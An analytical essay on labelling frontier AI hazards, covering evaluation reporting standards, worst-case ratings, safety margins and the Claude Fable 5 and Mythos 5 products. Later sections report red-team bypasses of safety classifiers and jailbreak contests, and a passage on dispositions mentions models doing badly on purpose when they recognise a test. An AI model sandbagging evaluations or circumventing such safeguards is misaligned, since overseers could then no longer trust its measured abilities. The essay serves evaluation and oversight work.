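It builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments on the draft by 31 March 2026 and described its adoption as voluntary. The draft starts with defining a test's purpose and choosing benchmarks to suit it. Researchers at Princeton University replied that accuracy alone is not enough and asked NIST to give more weight to reliability. Information about reliability would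 be useful on a hazard label too, since an attack that works once in fifty attempts calls for different precautions from one that works every time.

The European Union goes furthest. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes a voluntary code that developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed all of it, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not listed as a signatory. The underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission is due to start enforcing them a year later, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025).

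The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires a "Model Report" for each of the most advanced models. The developer must describe how it ran and scored each relevant test, how it drew out the model's abilities, and how scores compare across versions and test settings. The report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model's abilities fully drawn out, which is close to the difference between risk and hazard.

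The Code also sets a minimum for the test setup. Developers' tests must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario being assessed, and the way developers expect customers to use it, for example with equivalent harnesses and tools. So a company that plans to sell a model inside a programming agent can't satisfy the Code by testing it only as a chatbot.

Two other duties come closer to what a chemist would want. A developer must state the foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold. It must also update the report if it has reason to think that a change has seriously weakened that case. The Code's examples of such changes include access to more tools and more computing power at the time of use. Clearon's data sheet had no comparable entry for its decomposition temperature.

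All these duties concern the full report, so a short rating such as "High" can comply with them without naming any tool. The EU also has a short label, which classifies a model as posing "systemic risk". Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the Commission's research centre, describes this label as a trigger for stricter testing and oversight. The Code applies this label to "the model", which in risk assessment generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones with few or no safeguards. That term covers many configurations without identifying the dangerous ones.

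Putting the conditions on the label itself would therefore go further than these documents do. The practical argument for doing so is that many people will see the rating without the report, because a news story or a purchasing form will repeat "Critical" and omit the other hundred pages.

### How much developers disclose

The best evidence on compliance comes from chemical and biological tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reporting standard for these tests, developed with advice from 23 experts in government, research, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria, and a report scores 1, 0.5 or 0 on each.

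For half a point on STREAM's elicitation criterion, a developer must list its methods, including how it prompted the model and whether the model had tools or a harness. A full point also requires the limits on time or tokens, the sampling settings and a detailed account of how the testers designed the prompts. Separate criteria cover the exact model version and the safeguards that were active. STREAM scores only the reporting, so a developer could run a poor test, describe it fully and get top marks.

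In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used STREAM to grade three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the reports included full details of elicitation, an example question, or a concrete description of what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. Of 23 criteria, at least one report met 16 in part or in full, but scores for individual tests were lower. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another, and the Gemini report met no more than 5 of 19 for any test.

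One of their examples shows how missing information about test conditions can hide progress between models. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, the same as the older model o1. It had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. When SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but not that it differed from the recommended one or how the difference might affect the result. SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation when the o3 report came out.

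These grades need some caution because all three graders had helped write STREAM, and the reports they marked came out before the standard existed. But the graders sent their judgements to the companies and considered their objections. They picked companies already among the more open, so the rest of the industry probably did worse.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, covers more companies in *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The paper compares what eight developers, including Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies, report about elicitation with what the EU Code requires. It records practices such as flexible token limits in cyber tests and scores over five attempts in chemical and biological tests. Some of this information is therefore already public, though readers have to find it in long reports.

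Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra partly supports this. It describes the setup for the expert-led attacks but names no harness for the other cybersecurity tests, though OpenAI had advised outside testers four months earlier to report theirs.

### Keeping the label short

Supporters can point to chemistry to answer the objection that seven headings are too many for a label. Chemists put a few words on the drum and the rest in the data sheet, and an AI developer could do the same.

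The specimen below is an illustration, put together from facts that OpenAI has published about Astra. OpenAI has neither issued nor approved it.

> **ILLUSTRATION ONLY**
>
> **GPT-6 Astra. Cybersecurity: CRITICAL**
>
> This model can build working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system when run in Codex with source code, web access and up to 64 subagents. It may do more in other setups.

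The sheet behind it would follow OpenAI's list of fields.

| Field | Entry (illustration only) |
|---|---|
| Claim | What the model can do in a strong setup |
| Model and setting | GPT-6 Astra, Ultra effort |
| Harness | Standard Codex, with a limit of 64 subagents |
| Tools and information | Web access, the target's source code, debuggers and other common research tools |
| Human help | Experts supervised and checked results, but gave no ideas |
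| Time | Browser: 29 hours, then 12 more to adapt the attack to the official release. Operating system: under 12 hours |
| Tokens, cost and failed attempts | Not published |
| Effect of safeguards | In a separate test, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit under standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue |
| Results that point the other way | Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, in tests without public internet access |

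The label has fewer than 40 words. It leaves out the safeguards because "Critical" rates the hazard, and safeguards change the risk. A security team can learn from the label that the attacks came from a standard programming harness and not a secret setup inside OpenAI, which the word "Critical" alone doesn't show. The empty row in the sheet is also useful because it shows readers what OpenAI left out.

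Even so, the chemical comparison has limits. Everyone knows whether they have water, but far fewer know whether their harness is stronger or weaker than Codex with 64 subagents. A data sheet also helps only those who read it and draw the right conclusion, which Optima Belle's staff did not.

McCaslin and colleagues count a detail only if it appears in the model report itself, even if it has been published elsewhere by the developer or anyone else. That rule would help a little. OpenAI spread its account of Astra over a blog post, a system card and a launch-day summary. A single sheet with a fixed order of entries would at least save readers from having to search for the details.

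### Details that could help an attacker

Publishing a full description of a test can give everyone a way to misuse the model, such as a prompt that gets round its safeguards or a harness that makes it much better at hacking. Some details are also worth money to competitors. Reed and colleagues suspect these worries may explain why developers say so little about elicitation.

The usual reply is to give different readers different amounts of detail. Under the EU Code, a developer gives the Commission's AI Office the whole Model Report, redacted only where national security law requires it. The public gets at most a summary, from which the developer may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the safeguards. For developers without a regulator to report to, McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government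 AI institute, which states in the report what it checked. STREAM then gives the developer credit as if it had published the details.

Most of what a label needs isn't very sensitive. OpenAI has already published everything on the specimen label without naming the products that Astra attacked. It described in general terms how AISI's attack harness carried the pattern from turn to turn, without giving the pattern. The budget is a harder case because publishing that an attack costs $2,500 could encourage people to try it, but the people who defend hospitals and power grids need that figure more than almost any other.

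Supporters of disclosing the tools and conditions only to regulators also tend to overlook that the people who use the label won't see them. If only the AI Office in Brussels knows that a rating depends on web access, the rating is better founded, but the customer is no better informed. Confidential disclosure suits prompts and ways around the safeguards, but it is a poor reason for leaving out the name of the harness.

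### Tools that nobody tested

The most serious objection is that naming the tested tools may make people feel safe with untested ones. A reader who sees "in Codex with web access" may assume that the danger goes away in another harness or without web access. Optima Belle made this kind of mistake with the decomposition temperature.

If a model is still improving at the largest budget tried, OpenAI's guidance is that the report should describe the result as performance under that harness and budget, and make clear that it is only a lower bound. For example, when AISI raised the budget in one cyber test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the score was still rising at the end. The specimen label includes such a warning, "May do more in other setups." However, OpenAI offers no evidence that readers take these warnings in, and people are used to skipping the small print.

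How much it matters to name the tools and test conditions depends on whether the rating is high or low. A model deserves the high rating if it reaches a dangerous level of performance in at least one configuration that users could plausibly put together. One genuine success settles the question, and the label can name the configuration that produced it. But a model deserves the low rating only if it stays below that level in every such configuration. Testers can't try them all, so a list of the ones they tried can't prove that the low rating is right.

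Anthropic's judgement that its Claude Mythos 5 model falls short of CB-2, the level for novel chemical and biological weapons, is a low rating in this sense. If Anthropic added the tools and budget it had used, some readers might take the list as a guarantee about setups that aren't on it. Without the list, though, the rating seems to cover every setup, which is an even bigger claim on the same evidence. Chemists avoid this problem by using "unreactive" narrowly, so nobody who knows that sodium is unreactive under mineral oil concludes that it is safe in water.

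A label could also state the limits of a low rating. The EU Code already makes developers write down the conditions under which their case for release would fail, and a label could give the most important of them, for example "Retest if users gain access to laboratory design software". This would help a company that was about to connect that software, but it would help less if the change were a cleverer harness that no one had thought of when the developer wrote the label. Readers can learn from the named conditions what the testers tried, but they then have to judge whether their own setup is stronger, and few of them can.

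## The case for a short label based on the worst case or a standard test

Few readers can judge whether their own harness is stronger than the one named on a label. Supporters of a short label want one that doesn't require readers to make this judgment. Some propose a worst-case rating, which already allows for the strongest tools an attacker could plausibly bring. Others propose giving every model the same test. Either way, the label could be a single word, such as "Critical".

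### Rating a model for the strongest attacker

A chemical company chooses what goes into its own tanks, but an AI developer has less control because attackers pick their own harness. An attacker who fails with a simple harness will look for a better one. A hospital's security team gains little from learning that an attack worked in Codex if its attackers use something else. The team needs to know the most that a capable attacker could do with the model.

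Developers also need a rating they can act on. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI's guideline is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough for "Critical". A rating of "Critical in Codex, High elsewhere" would leave it unclear whether to halt, and the cautious choice is to follow the worse rating.

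OpenAI therefore says its tests should approximate "the full capability" that the attacker it has in mind could get out of the model. Testers use the strongest settings, a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best harnesses available at the time. If OpenAI plans to release the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), testers should also fine-tune the model, or train it further, because attackers could do the same. The worst case thus depends partly on how a company releases a model, so the same model could deserve a higher rating as a download than as an online service.

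The framework's definition of "Critical" for cybersecurity mentions tools but doesn't specify which ones. Its first condition is about "a tool-augmented model". The versions OpenAI has published since are slightly less complete. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, a post from August 2026, leaves out "tool-augmented" when it restates the condition.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, describes people and money instead. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is a system that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now holds such projects back. Anthropic has in mind a well-resourced user, such as a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading programmes. Such a team could build or buy a good harness, so the threshold allows for one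 without naming it.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds called "Critical Capability Levels". Google identifies foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets each level at the minimum capability a model would need to cause that harm, assuming no safeguards. Its testers try to add suitable harnesses and computing power to assess the systems people will probably build with the model.

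| Threshold | What the model can do | Tools, people or money in the definition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "Critical", cybersecurity | Build attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or carry out novel attacks from a high-level goal | Unspecified tools and no human intervention for the first; only a high-level goal from a person for the second |
| OpenAI, "Critical", biology | Help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle | An expert for the first; unspecified "tools and equipment" and no human intervention for the second |
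| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists | A well-resourced team |
| Anthropic, automated AI research | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers | A cost within a factor of five of competitive |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | None, but Google compares with a world without generative AI |

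None of these thresholds specifies a harness. Anthropic's cost limit comes closest to a test condition, since it rules out a model that could do the research only at an absurd price.

### Safety margins

A worst-case rating has to allow for harnesses that nobody has built yet and for what the testers missed. Developers can do this with a safety margin, the gap between the score at which they act and the score at which they think the model becomes dangerous.

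Suppose the dangerous score on some test is 60%. The testers believe a skilled attacker could get 8 points more out of the model than they did. They also expect better harnesses to add 3 points a month, and they plan to test again in four months. They should then act if the model scores 60 − 8 − (3 × 4) = 40%. All of these figures are estimates, so the margin is only as accurate as the testers' guesses about other people's effort and future software.

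Google calls the lower score an "alert threshold". It is meant to warn the company that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google says it may test more often or move the threshold if progress is faster than expected. It may also adjust the threshold if a model sets off the alert but Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level. That is reasonable if the first threshold was too cautious, but it also lets a company in a hurry raise the threshold instead of acting on the warning.

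Google says its tests must be conservative because outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own testers do. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone else to work much harder than it does, so it may use its own rate of progress as evidence. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template for developers, ties the safety margin to how uncertain the measurements are.

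In August 2026 OpenAI used a margin without giving a number. After a few days of tests on Astra, it announced that it could not rule out that the model met the "Critical" threshold, and it tightened its controls before reaching a final view. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new security rules, and began monitoring the model whenever it was used as an agent, including in training and testing. On 1 September, 25 days after the announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold.

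The precaution turned out to be justified, but a false alarm would have been expensive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the cost of the new monitoring at about 20% in extra computing, and reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework as well. (Hugging Face is a site where people share AI models.)

In 2024, METR tried to make the guess about attackers' effort more systematic. It wanted a score that reflected what people could get a model to do with a plausible amount of extra work, without testers having to do all that work first. Testers were to practise on one set of tasks, then run the model on another and sort its failures by how easy they would be to fix.

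METR called a failure "spurious" if a small change would fix it on almost any task. Examples include refusals and bugs that cut off the model's instructions. METR advised testers to fix these or count the run as a success. Other failures, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult technical idea, have no obvious fix. METR advised testers to try to fix these on the practice tasks, but to count any that remain as failures in the final score. METR also described "tradeoffs", such as an agent that checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to hurry would help on that task but might hurt on others.

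At the end, the testers would say that they knew of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that their margin was large enough. Ideally, another team would then try to prove them wrong. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way and described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". OpenAI still followed the idea later, when it counted Astra's refusals on biology questions as correct answers.

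### Two sets of conditions in one document

A worst-case setup suits a hazard rating, but it can be wrong for other safety questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports safety tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, two models that the company updated in ChatGPT in August. OpenAI measured dangerous capabilities at maximum reasoning effort, which lets a model think the most before it answers. It measured safety behaviour, such as whether a model follows the rules on violence or self-harm, at the lowest effort setting in the product, because that setting covers the vast majority of use.

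Both choices make sense, because an attacker will turn the effort up and most people will leave it alone. But the results describe different configurations. Sol's answers stayed within the rules on 95.9% of deliberately difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing. A label that put "High" next to "95.9% safe" would suggest that Sol behaves that well at its most capable, which OpenAI did not measure. A label that covers both hazard and safety behaviour needs two sets of conditions or two separate lines.

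In the introduction, OpenAI writes that maximum effort gives "an upper bound of capabilities", but it later calls the same kind of capability results a lower bound, as it does for Astra. Effort is only one thing an attacker can change. Testing at maximum effort may show the most that effort can add, but the worst case across all harnesses could still be higher. A worst-case rating should therefore treat the result as a lower bound.

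Testers also have to decide how to count attempts. OpenAI ran the models through simulated computer networks and gave a pass if a model succeeded at least once in 16 tries. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 56% chance of passing (1 − 0.95¹⁶). The rule is sensible if the attacker can keep trying. On CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications, OpenAI measured success on a single try, partly because an attacker who needs many tries is easier to detect.

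Even 16 tries can miss an ability that a model has. In one scenario, the model has to use a known flaw to steal login details and change a network's rules. GPT-5.3 Codex passed, GPT-5.4 failed, GPT-5.5 passed and the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol failed. OpenAI's models probably didn't lose the ability twice, so a failure here is weak evidence that a model can't do the task.

Worst-case labels are also coarse. Sol passed 83.3% of the network scenarios it ran and Luna 61.5%. Sol also cleared the "High" threshold on CVE-Bench, and Luna did not. OpenAI rated both "High" in cybersecurity, so a customer can't tell from the label that Sol is better at hacking. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had reported curves of performance against reasoning effort instead of single scores. A curve shows much more, including how much effort a result takes, but it won't fit on a short label.

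### Whether a capability belongs to the model

Supporters of a short label can also argue that a model's capability is what philosophers call a disposition, a property that a thing has even when nothing brings it out. A glass is fragile while it stands safely on a shelf, and dropping it only reveals the fragility. If that is right, a good harness only reveals a capability the model already had, and the label can name the model alone.

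Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin (2024) develop an account along these lines in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* Roughly, a model that would reliably succeed at something if it "tried" has the capability to do it. They call this a conditional analysis, because it explains a capability by what would happen if a condition held. Much of their paper defines precisely what "tried" means for language models.

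The analysis fits what testers do. If a model refuses a question, it hasn't tried to answer, so the refusal isn't evidence that it couldn't. The same goes for a model that does badly on purpose because it recognises a test. A glass packed in foam is still fragile even if it won't break when dropped, and philosophers say the foam masks the fragility. Refusal training can mask a capability in the same way, which is why OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses.

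But whether a model "would succeed if it tried" still depends on its tools, information and time, which the phrase leaves out. Astra used Codex and the browser's source code to attack the hardened browser, and the attack took 41 hours. Without any means of running a program, Astra would almost certainly have failed, no matter how OpenAI's experts asked.

A label can deal with them in two ways. It can name them, as in "would succeed if it tried in Codex with web access". Or it can generalise: there is some harness, among those an attacker could plausibly use, in which the model would succeed if it tried. Zhang and colleagues write B(M, H) for the score of model M in harness H. If H also covers the tools and the budget, the worst-case score is

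W(M) = the largest B(M, H) for any H in the plausible set

H is no longer part of the result, so the label can leave it out. On the most charitable reading, OpenAI's phrase "with the right tools and access" means that such a setup exists. But the worst-case score still depends on which setups count as plausible. If one company includes 64 subagents and another stops at a single agent, the same model can get two different scores, and readers couldn't tell why from a short label.

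The dispositional account is a good reason to attribute a capability to the model, but not to leave out the conditions, because physical dispositions depend on conditions too. Some steels bend at room temperature but crack in severe cold, so an engineer needs to know the temperature at which a steel turns brittle. Sodium's tendency to react with water is also a disposition, and chemists name the water when they describe it.

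The plausible set also has to exclude harnesses that do the model's work for it. If a harness already contains a finished attack, almost any model could "succeed" by starting it. METR's distinction between failures helps here. Telling a model how its tools work would help on nearly every task and probably reveals an ability the model already had, but a hint that solves one particular task supplies the missing ability. Fine-tuning is harder to classify, because a little may restore a skill that safety training had suppressed, while a lot may teach a new one.

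One of Google's thresholds depends on what a model has already done rather than what it could do. A model reaches the company's "acceleration" level for AI research only when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" well beyond historical rates. This is like calling a glass fragile only after it breaks. Waiting for results may work for AI research, where Google can watch its own progress, but nobody would want to do the same for biological weapons.

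### One test for every model

The other argument for a short label relies on a standard test rather than the worst case. If every model attempts the same tasks in the same harness under the same scoring rules, a single number is enough to compare them, much as the UN test can rank oxidisers by burning them all with cellulose. A reader who knows nothing about harnesses can then see, for example, that this year's model is far more capable than last year's, though not what the best attacker could do with it.

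METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a good example of such a number, the time horizon. METR first finds out how long each of more than a hundred tasks takes a skilled person. It pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. It then runs each model six times on every task, with a limit on tokens and time, and has people check suspicious successes.

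Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. In a simple form,

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and k sets how quickly the model's chances fall as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If h is two hours and k is 1, the model should succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones. METR also publishes the horizon for 80% success, which in this example would be half an hour.

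The result is easy to misread even though it is a single number. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the horizon can't replace a biology rating.

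Standard tests also become less useful as models improve. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon measurements, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A test with this limit can't reliably tell the strongest models apart, and those are the models that most need a hazard label.

The more basic objection is that a fixed harness can favour some models. A model that learned to use one set of tools may waste steps in a harness that offers another, or may call a tool that isn't there. METR's 2024 list of spurious failures includes calling missing tools and getting a simple format wrong. In a shared harness, such failures would lower one model's score but not another's, and could change which model scores higher.

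METR avoids much of this by letting the harness vary somewhat between models. It tries each model on a small practice set, picks a harness that suits the model, such as Codex or Claude Code (Anthropic's harness for programming), and corrects spurious failures before the main test. This is probably fairer, but the time horizon then depends partly on how well METR chose and adjusted the harness, which the single number doesn't show.

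A fixed test is also riskier for hazard labels than for leaderboards. Developers want high leaderboard scores but have a reason to avoid a high hazard rating, which brings costly safeguards. A developer that knew the tasks and the harness could train a model to fail that test while keeping most of the dangerous ability. In 2024, METR gave this risk as a reason for testers to actively draw out a model's abilities. The risk is smaller for chemical regulators, because a manufacturer would struggle to make an oxidiser that burns slowly with cellulose but quickly with everything else.

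## The case for labelling the deployed system instead of the model

Labels based on named conditions, worst-case ratings or standard tests apply to the model. Supporters of a product label would instead label the system people use, including its safeguards, its connected tools and, often, limits on who can log in.

*AI safety is not a model property*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), makes the best-known argument for looking beyond the model. One example is a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email's text may mention only an urgent deadline, while the malicious content is on the linked web page, which the model has no access to. A developer could reliably stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Similarly, a propagandist can create disinformation by asking a model for accurate summaries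 of news stories and adding misleading context afterwards.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They also listed sexual images made without consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person shown had consented.

Their argument works better for safeguards than for hazard labels. It explains why a model can't pick out the emails it should refuse to write, but a label could still give a rating of how well the model writes them. They also want testers to find out what attackers could do with the best models, as an early warning, which is close to the purpose of a worst-case rating. The defences they prefer, such as email scanners, are outside both the model and the AI product, so a product label wouldn't cover them either. The email example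 is also a little dated. A working attack on a browser is much closer to being harmful by itself than an email is, although defenders write such attacks too.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements for either side don't help. That seems right about where to put safeguards, but it doesn't settle what a hazard label should rate.

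*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) points out that engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use. For a self-driving car, this means stating the road layout, speed limits and weather. Work on the most advanced AI models usually looks at dangers that go beyond any one application. The engineers' approach resembles the CSB's conclusion that rules on reactive chemicals should cover process conditions.

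*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the hazard also depends on the user. Attackers start with different resources, such as money, expertise or a laboratory, so a model may supply everything one attacker lacks and leave another far short. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether people completed the practical work. CSIS concludes that testers should state the harmful outcome, the attacker and the resources the attacker already has.

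A product can also be much safer than its model because it can do so little. *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, an essay on the engineer Jeffrey Snover's website, describes a hypothetical system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", however clever its model is. Claude Security, a real example, scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. Only vetted users can directly reach the model it runs on, Claude Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic offers Claude Security to all its Claude Enterprise customers.

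### Labels like those on prescription drugs

A detailed proposal already exists for labelling medical AI by its use. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT describes the "responsible-use labels" that she and Elaine Nsoesie of Boston University want for AI in health care. The labels would be modelled on those that US regulators require for prescription drugs, and would state when, where and how the AI is meant to be used.

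The label should give the date of the training data because medical practice changes, and a model trained on hospital records from the Covid-19 pandemic learned from unusual conditions. It should also give the place, since models tend to do worse when a hospital somewhere else adopts them. For a model that predicts one outcome, a doctor may need little more than these two entries. A general-purpose model can do so many things that its label also has to list approved and unapproved uses. Ghassemi's example is a model that a developer has tested for turning clinical notes into billing codes. The label could warn that the model overbills for certain conditions, and a hospital shouldn't then use the model to decide which patients see a specialist, even though it is capable of doing so.

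Ghassemi proposes that developers and the organisations deploying the system write the first version of the label, and that someone, possibly a US health agency, check the claims before use. She expects the duty to disclose to make developers more careful about their training data.

A product label that lists approved uses suits a hospital that wants to use a system properly. It is less useful against an attacker, who won't be put off by the words "unapproved use". Drug labels in the United States partly address this problem, because they can include sections on abuse and overdose alongside the approved uses. A product label for AI could likewise describe the effects of misuse.

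### Two products from one model

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one set of weights as two products. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organisations that defend important software.

Anthropic says the cyber safeguards on Fable 5 screen all traffic with a probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity. The probe sends anything suspicious to a separate AI classifier, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. If a conversation is blocked in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 receive a refusal with a reason by default, but they can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer.

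Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on cyber tasks with the safeguards off. It gave no scores for Fable 5, because the classifiers consistently triggered on these tests and Fable 5 would therefore perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8.

| Test | What the figure measures | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8, standing in for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Attempts that turned known browser crashes into a full working attack | 88.4% | 8.8% |
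| ExploitBench | Average share of 16 steps towards a full attack | 78% | 40% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets on which the model gained at least some control over what the program writes to memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| CyberGym | Known flaws reproduced on one try | 83.8% | 78.1% |

A label calling the model very good at building browser attacks would be right for Mythos 5. A label calling it poor at this would be right for Fable 5, at least for someone who isn't trying to get round the safeguards. Neither label is a mistake about the weights, since each describes a different configuration. (The Firefox test left out some of the browser's usual defences, so neither figure is a success rate against an ordinary user's browser.)

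The right-hand column is an inference, but some direct evidence supports it. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench attempts, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. Anthropic also reported in its launch post that Fable 5 made no progress on cyber tests when the company blocked flagged requests without passing them on. So the same weights could produce a working Firefox attack in 88% of attempts, about 9%, or perhaps none, depending on the product and its settings.

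The CyberGym row shows that Opus 4.8 is still a capable assistant for hackers, so Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) goes too far when it reports that the model lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Handing a request over to Opus 4.8 makes a large difference to building attacks but a small one to reproducing known flaws, and a product label would need to distinguish the two.

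Outside the blocked subjects, the two products are nearly the same. Anthropic's early data showed no handover in more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions. On single harmful requests across 16 policy areas, Fable 5 gave harmless answers 96.94% of the time and Mythos 5 97.09%. Adding the standing instructions that Anthropic uses on its website raised Fable 5's figure to 98.51%. For these requests, where people use Fable 5 matters more than whether they use it or Mythos 5.

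Anthropic's official ratings, CB-1 and the lower of two cyber tiers, both describe the model without the safeguards. Customers can tell from the product name whether a version has the safeguards, but Fable 5 has no separate hazard rating.

### When the safeguards fail

A product label is accurate only while the safeguards work. Anthropic expects its cyber classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", which is short compared with the life of a product.

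The test results for Fable 5's safeguards are good but mixed. An automated attacker that could go back and retry after each refusal got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8. The UK's AI Security Institute took only a few hours to find a way to get answers to single questions about hacking. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of an attack, but not a long attack in full. In a public contest, people made about 100,000 attempts to break similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. Two attempts succeeded on particular tasks, and none found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks most or all hacking tasks. But the contestants couldn't automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, as a real attacker might.

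An average would hide much of this danger. Suppose a bypass works on a fraction q of attempts and gives the attacker the full strength of Mythos 5. Fable 5's average score on the Firefox test would then be (8.8 + 79.6q)%, or about 13% if q is 5%. But someone with a universal jailbreak could score close to 88% every time, and could give the method to others.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it shut both products off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99%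 of cases but also flagged harmless programming requests more often.

Anthropic found that every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. If so, the bypass didn't make Fable 5 more dangerous than its product label would have implied. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company had a lot to lose in the dispute, though it says government researchers also judged the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The order covered Mythos 5 even though the bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards, which suggests officials were worried about the underlying model. Their letter gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

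Anyone who stole the weights could run them without the classifiers, and the label on Fable 5 wouldn't show what the thief could do with them. Anthropic admitted that a sophisticated, well-resourced state could have "a significant chance" of reaching the model's unguarded biological abilities if it made a determined attempt, for example by theft, but didn't think such states were making this a priority.

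Nobody has to steal an open-weight model, because anyone can download it. A company may build a well-guarded chatbot on such a model, and an accurate label for the chatbot would give no warning about the downloadable version. The weights do include refusal training, but users can fine-tune it away. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the safety difference between open and closed models might be small for some kinds of misuse, since the defences should mostly be elsewhere anyway. They did see one advantage in closed models, because the company can look back over an account's queries and spot misuse. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly for this purpose, which it couldn't do for a copy running on someone else's computer.

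### One label for the model and one for the product

Supporters of product labels can reply that the model needs a label too. The two labels below are illustrations based on Anthropic's figures, and Anthropic has issued neither.

An illustrative model label could read: "With safeguards off, the model behind Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 built a working attack in 88% of attempts on known Firefox flaws, in a test without all the browser's defences. It may do more in other setups."

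> **Illustrative product label**
>
> **Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps, June 2026**
>
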